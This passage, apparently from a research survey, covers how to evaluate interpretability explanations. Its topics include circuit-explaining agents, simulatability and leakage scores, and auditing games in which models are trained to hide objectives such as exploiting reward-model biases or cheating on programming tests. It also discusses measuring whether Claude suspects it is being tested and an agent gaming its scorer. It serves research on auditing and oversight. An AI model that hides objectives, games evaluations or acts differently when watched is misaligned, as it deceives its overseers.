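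The expert wrote that a third feature predicts a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. Detection tests claims about inputs, so the low score is weak evidence that the expert was wrong about the output.

The first reading is still possible. Parkhamchuk and Payne set five criteria themselves, such as covering edge cases and mentioning effects on the output, and consider the experts' explanations better because they meet these criteria. But they report no independent test in which the experts' explanations did better overall. Descriptions written by another copy of the scorer may also be easier for the scorer to apply. People could do the scoring instead, as in He and colleagues' test, where annotators used explanations to pick out the activating text.

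Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the features limit the scores, because many have no clean one-sentence explanation. This may be why the agent couldn't beat Delphi, but it doesn't explain why the experts scored below both. A high score was possible on the five features whose activation was most concentrated on a single token, where the agent averaged 91.6% and the experts 70.0%.

The agent's behaviour is a further reason to distrust the scores. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. In one run it tried 45 rewordings of an explanation to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. It rarely used steering, which would have revealed effects on the output but did not raise its score. A simple script outscored both the agent and Delphi by trying several ways of writing an explanation and keeping the one that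 scored highest.

### Six published circuits as an answer key

Comparing a machine-written explanation with a published human analysis avoids the scorer's difficulty with long explanations, because a judge only has to decide whether the two describe the same role. Haklay and colleagues collected six studies in which researchers had identified a circuit, described its components and grouped those with similar roles.

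| Task | Subject model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John" (IOI) | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| "Mary and John" (IOI) | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete a date range with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Name the colour of a listed object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

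Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and 20 prompts for each task. It studied one component at a time by inspecting attention patterns, swapping in activations from other prompts, and using the logit lens, which shows the words that a component's output favours. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions. For comparison, a "one-shot" system gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation straight away.

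GPT-5 acted as the judge and matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The researchers calculated three scores:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose explanations GPT-5 matched to the right published group.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* tests the descriptions of the agent's groups.
- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions and compares the groupings. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible agree. If the experts have groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and the agent has {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, four of the five components agree and the score is 80%.

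For the second score, the researchers take each of the agent's groups, calculate the share of its components that GPT-5 matched to the right published group, and average these shares. If three of the four components in one group are right and another group's only component is right, the score is (3/4 + 1)/2, or 87.5%. A group with one component therefore counts as much as a group with 40.

Both systems looked competitive with the human analyses, although they usually didn't match them completely. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system. Some of this success may have been easy, because in the date-range circuit one published group contains all the heads and the other contains all the MLPs, so a system could group all 12 components correctly without running an experiment.

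### When the answer key is wrong

Some disagreements came from the published explanations. The "previous-token" label mentioned earlier fitted its head in only 42% of ordinary texts. It might still fit the "Mary and John" prompts it was written for, but the agent's own experiments didn't consistently show the pattern either.

In the box task, the original study labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the requested box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 prompts. According to their figures, 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in fewer than half of the prompts, and one did so in 2%. For another head, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt highest 66% of the time.

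These checks don't show that the label is wrong for the group as a whole. Swapping in a head's activation from another prompt rarely made the correct answer more likely, so the heads were not generally working against that answer. But an agent could lose points for correctly describing some of these heads differently.

### Right answers without the research

Comparing final answers also ignores how a system reached them. The agent tested its ideas by writing new prompts, for example by replacing the people in the "Mary and John" task with companies. The one-shot system couldn't run such tests, but the scores didn't reflect this difference.

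In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) compared their own agent, HyVE, which has to test each hypothesis by intervening on the model, with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Each agent identified the circuit's overall task 76.7% of the time. Yet Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four cases it inferred the task from examples without loading the model.

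One remedy is to check the research as well as the answer. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reruns a project's code and tests whether its findings hold in new settings. On 30 interpretability projects, including ten by humans, the agent agreed with human reviewers more than 80% of the time. Versions that couldn't run the code averaged about 45%. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems the humans had found, plus 51 others. Some of those 51 may be false alarms, because the agent ran three times and a failure in any one run counted as a problem. Human reviewers generally rated the agent's assessments as correct, but these reviewers were three of the paper's authors.

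### Memory and guesswork

A system can also skip the research if it has memorized the answer. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the GPT-2 circuit for the "Mary and John" task from memory. It named all 16 heads in five of the six published groups and gave their roles, with only two incorrect additions. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss. Claude didn't mention recognising the task during its analysis, rarely used the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. To find out whether it relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

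$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't account for the results. Accuracy hardly changed below that level, perhaps because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because it found the real pattern despite the noise. If a head consistently attends to "Mary" and the shuffling moves that attention to a different word each time, comparing several prompts could still reveal the pattern.

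Claude could also make good guesses about a circuit it didn't remember. It said it didn't recognise the box task, but from one example it described an algorithm much like the published one. The task requires a model to link objects to boxes, find the requested box and copy its contents, and there are few ways to describe those steps.

Khan and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by using 84 of the planted InterpBench circuits and leaving out the "Mary and John" task. With the best of four models for each measure, HyVE chose the right category for 79% of components and identified 83% of tasks, but its detailed descriptions scored only 0.59 out of 1. Two people who graded a sample against the known answers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for component descriptions (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

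They also tested HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight of ten descriptions were correct and two were partly correct. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, only one was correct, mostly because it mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it. Researchers had published the circuit after both models' reported training cutoffs, so Claude is unlikely to have succeeded by memorisation. But people had again written the reference answers, this time from their own interventions, so the test could still penalise an agent for noticing something they had missed.

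### Exchanging components with the same role

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers separately exchange the weights that determine where a head attends (called KQ) and those that determine what it writes (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

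$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

where each JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the exchange. They measured this on 40 prompts per task.

They then used the silhouette score to test whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

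$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a$ = 0.1 and $b$ = 0.2 scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average score for each grouping.

| Task | Random | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
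| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on every task, which suggests that the test measures something real. Both automated systems also beat random groups but usually scored well below the experts. The earlier comparison had made this gap look smaller. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published ones. The exception was Pythia, where the rank correlation was only 0.03.

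Even the experts' scores are low on a scale that goes up to 1. The agent's best grouping of the acronym heads scored 0.30, while the experts' grouping scored 0.16. The experts may have grouped those heads badly, or the agent may have been lucky in one of its 15 attempts.

The explanations also don't affect the test score. An agent that grouped the right heads together would get the same score even if it described them all as detecting punctuation. An agent that recited the published GPT-2 groups from memory would match the experts' score of 0.21 without running any experiments.

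Exchanging weights is also an imperfect test of whether two heads do the same job. Two heads that barely affect the output will seem interchangeable even if they do different things. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but stop working when exchanged, because each is adapted to the activations of its own layer. The method also doesn't cover MLPs, and the heads in the date-range circuit all belong to one group, so it can't score that circuit. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose between several runs of the same system.

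## Predicting and acting with the explanation

Researchers can compare an explanation with published analyses only where experts have already done the work. They can also judge an explanation by what it lets a reader do, such as predict the subject model's answers or find out what is wrong with the model. They can observe whether the reader succeeds even if nobody knows the correct explanation.

### Predicting the next answer

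A model is *simulatable* if an observer can predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models become easier to predict when they explain their own answers. In one task, a model diagnoses heart disease from a patient's profile and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the profile and diagnosis, then guesses the first model's diagnosis for a similar patient, who might differ only in age. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

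If the predictor's accuracy is $A_0$ without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, then

$$\text{gain} = A_1 - A_0, \qquad \text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Suppose the predictor gets 80 of 100 answers right without explanations and 86 with them. The gain is 6 percentage points. The predictor had 20 errors to correct, so the normalized gain is 6/20, or 30%. The normalized gain becomes unstable when the predictor is already very accurate. If it started with 98 right answers, one more would raise the normalized gain by 50 percentage points.

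The comparison is necessary because people are poor judges of whether an explanation helps. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) collected people's ratings of explanations and found that the ratings did not predict how helpful the explanations were.

### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also help a predictor simply by stating the answer, which Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) called leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. In their test, the predictor had to guess the model's answer to the same question that the explanation was about. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation said that running too hard leaves you exhausted, which reveals the answer "exhaustion" even to someone who hasn't read the question.

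To correct for leakage, they checked whether the predictor could name the answer from the explanation alone. They calculated the gain separately for explanations that leaked and those that didn't, and averaged the two:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac12\big(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\big)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. They raise the number of correct predictions in that group from 63 to 90, a gain of 30 percentage points. The other ten explanations lower the number from 7 to 5, a loss of 20 points. The overall gain is 25 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is only 5.

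The results were similar for a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The predictor was right 93.7% of the time with the model's explanations, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points because explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the predictor. People's ratings depended more on whether an explanation leaked the answer than on how well the predictor did when given both the question and the explanation.

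Leakage is not a fault in itself, and about 97% of the human-written explanations for this task leaked. The remaining 3% then determine half the adjusted score, which can make the score noisy. Mayne and colleagues largely avoid this problem by asking about a different patient. Their predictor also sees the original answer both with and without the explanation, so repeating that answer does not improve an explanation's score.

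### Models that explain their own answers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Most of the questions came from real datasets, and the questions in each pair differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved prediction, with normalized gains between 11% and 37% when averaged over five predictors. The gains varied more by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

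Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the errors. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalized gain of 78%, but the measured gain was 36%.

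The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. This lowered the normalized gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and they conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacements kept 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of how a model might reach the answer, which another model can supply. Such an account may still be true, since different models may weigh the evidence in similar ways.

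The benefit also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped readers predict how a model would summarize news, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and model judges predict a model's behavior, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions.

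Training can improve these scores. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. They rewarded written reasoning that let a predictor tell whether the model would have answered differently without the cue. This led to a 35-point gain on a score that combines detecting real influence with avoiding false alarms. On more general variations of the questions, the predictor's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the training also failed to carry over to cues that argue against an answer, so the models seem to have learned mainly to report the kind of influence they were trained on.

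### Finding a hidden objective

Prediction tests specify what the reader should predict, but an auditor may not know what to look for. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective and ask investigators to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

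Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same kind of subject model to test whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) help AI investigators. Their subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

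The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the subject model and, depending on the condition, also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. To succeed, a report had to establish that the subject model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grading instructions until Opus's grades agreed with theirs, and then kept the instructions fixed. They also added a clause that gives credit for evidence from the model's internals, because an earlier version had undervalued such evidence. The change is reasonable, but it helps agents with an NLA more than agents that can only search.

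Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations of the model's answer, and found a reference to known reward-model biases. SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA mainly helped agents connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

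The NLA did not improve on simple search when agents had only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, and the NLA improved their success rate.

It is less clear that the NLA read the answer from the activations. Its own training data didn't include the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the subject model, which had learned them, so the verbalizer might have been recalling them itself. One piece of evidence against this is that NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, although they did mention specific habits. A more direct test would be to feed activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the original verbalizer. The dependence on the layer is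 also a practical problem. The researchers chose their layer using earlier work on this kind of model, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that guidance.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from one subject model may not generalize, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

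An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and it made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right, so some successes may have been lucky. The table gives the success rates for chat alone and for chat with some of the added tools.

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
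| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another model to write many varied prompts and didn't look inside the subject model. Tools that used the subject model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest setting, where models had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. They lowered it by about 4 points when the training against confession was stronger.

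A tool can reveal relevant evidence without helping the agent. One subject model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. An SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Steering the model towards honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

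SAEs did better with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Agents found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and in 1 of 16 with chat alone. However, two of the tools that wrote varied prompts led them to it in 15 of 16. If Sheshadri and colleagues had compared SAEs only with chat, the result would have looked like strong evidence for using SAEs.

### Behaviours nobody planted

The same tools may be less useful when nobody has planted the behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an agent looked for surprising answers to ordinary prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B wrongly said in 26 of 30 answers that a function called `randomNum(max, min)` returned numbers up to `max`. The function adds `min` to the result, so it can return higher numbers. After the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made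 the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the original conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. In the true cases, the frequency had changed by at least 50 points, and in the false cases by at most 15. Opus could also consult an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

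None of the tools helped the predictors. Across all the settings tested for Gemma, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result also held with a second subject model and with predictors from two other companies. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. A judge found an explicit statement of cause in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

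Karvonen and colleagues suggest why this differs from some auditing games. Training a model to have a hidden behaviour can leave concepts in its activations that are unrelated to the current prompt, so an investigator can look for anything out of place. With a natural behaviour like Gemma's mistake, the predictor can already see the cause in the prompt. This also limits the negative result, because the test only includes behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt, and auditors most need these tools when no such edit is available.

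Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for suggesting hypotheses, which others can then verify. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an NLA was needed to come up with the hypotheses. They described the behaviours in four of the published case studies to two Claude models that predate the NLA paper, and asked the models to guess the causes. For each behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. People who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, asking a capable model for its best guesses takes little work and is a good baseline for any tool that suggests explanations.

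### Suspicion of being tested

Nobody can check a model's beliefs by editing a prompt and counting its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it didn't say so. They took NLA explanations from 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as suspicious if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of them. They then tried three manipulations that should change how strongly the model suspects a test:

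- They compared test prompts with conversations from ordinary use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those Opus never voiced any suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50 responses.
- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measure rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although several of the differences were within the noise.

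These results suggest that the measure tends to rise when suspicion should rise. They don't show that it is calibrated, meaning that a reading of 20% corresponds to a 20% belief. If the model's true belief were 10% on one prompt and 60% on another, readings of 2% and 8% would pass these checks as easily as readings of 30% and 95%. To calibrate the measure, researchers would need cases where they know how strong the model's belief is.

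The readings also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation independently has a 1% chance of mentioning a test, the chance that at least one of $n$ explanations does is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

This is about 10% for 10 tokens, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200, even though the model's belief is the same in each case. Sampling can also miss suspicion altogether. On a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly voiced suspicion, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

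Even the direction could have another explanation. Both of the flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing tests, so the measure can respond to the topic rather than to a belief. The steering added a direction for "being tested" at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have described what the researchers added. Making a prompt more realistic also removes wording typical of exams. The three manipulations are good evidence that NLAs can detect a representation of testing, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld also draw this distinction.

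### Repairing a faulty agent

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose EvalXRL, a test of methods for explaining the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learn from rewards. They have not yet published results. The researchers would break an agent on purpose and give a coding model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, one explanation method to help it repair the agent. The coding model could use the method repeatedly, change the code and retrain the agent.

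In one planned fault, an agent collects treasure on a grid but values future rewards too little. Each step of delay should multiply a reward's value by 0.99, but the faulty agent uses 0.3. A large treasure worth 10 that is four steps away is then worth $10 \times 0.3^4$, or about 0.08, while a small treasure worth 1 that is one step away is worth 0.3, so the agent goes for the small one. With the correct setting, the values would be about 9.6 and 0.99.

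If $P$ is the agent's performance, the repair score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose the original agent scores 100 and the broken one 40. A coding model that restores it to 85 has a repair score of 0.75. If the same coding model reaches 70 without any explanation method, its score is 0.5, so the method deserves credit for only 0.25. The researchers also plan to tell the coding model exactly what the fault is, to see how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair.

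Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a true symptom that isn't the cause. They will also report scores without the lower limit of 0, because that limit would make a harmful method look useless rather than harmful. The results with steering towards honesty make their prediction believable.

This test is better than asking whether the coding model "found the bug" in that nobody has to judge the model's account of the cause. But a method could raise the repair score without improving anyone's understanding, for example by pointing to the right setting for the wrong reason. The score also depends on the documentation and examples supplied with each method. The researchers suggest a similar test on language models with planted faults, where the explanations would be closer to those that auditors use.

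### Usefulness and truth

A false explanation can help people predict a model's decisions when the test cases don't expose its error. Suppose a model approves loans by postcode, but the explanation it writes gives income as the basis. If the two rules give the same decision for 95 of 100 test applicants, a predictor who trusts the explanation will be right 95 times. If the predictor was right 70 times without it, the normalized gain is 25/30, or 83%. Yet a regulator who relied on the explanation would miss discrimination against certain neighbourhoods. Applicants with a high income and a rejected postcode would expose the error, but only if the test designers think to include them.

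A low gain doesn't show that an explanation is false, since a capable predictor may have already worked out the same thing. The choice of predictor can also reverse the result. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong. A test with only weak predictors would have made this training seem successful.

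An explanation may also be true without answering the investigator's question. In Anthropic's auditing game, the SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes. The feature accurately described one of the subject model's habits and would help someone predict its recipes, but it didn't lead agents to the reason for the habit.

Even a false lead may be useful to an auditor if it is easy to check. NLA explanations prompted the search that found the mismatched translations behind Claude's Russian replies. Those translations would be evidence of the cause even if every explanation had been a confabulation. The explanations about suspicion of being tested are harder to use this way because no training file or prompt edit would settle whether they are true.
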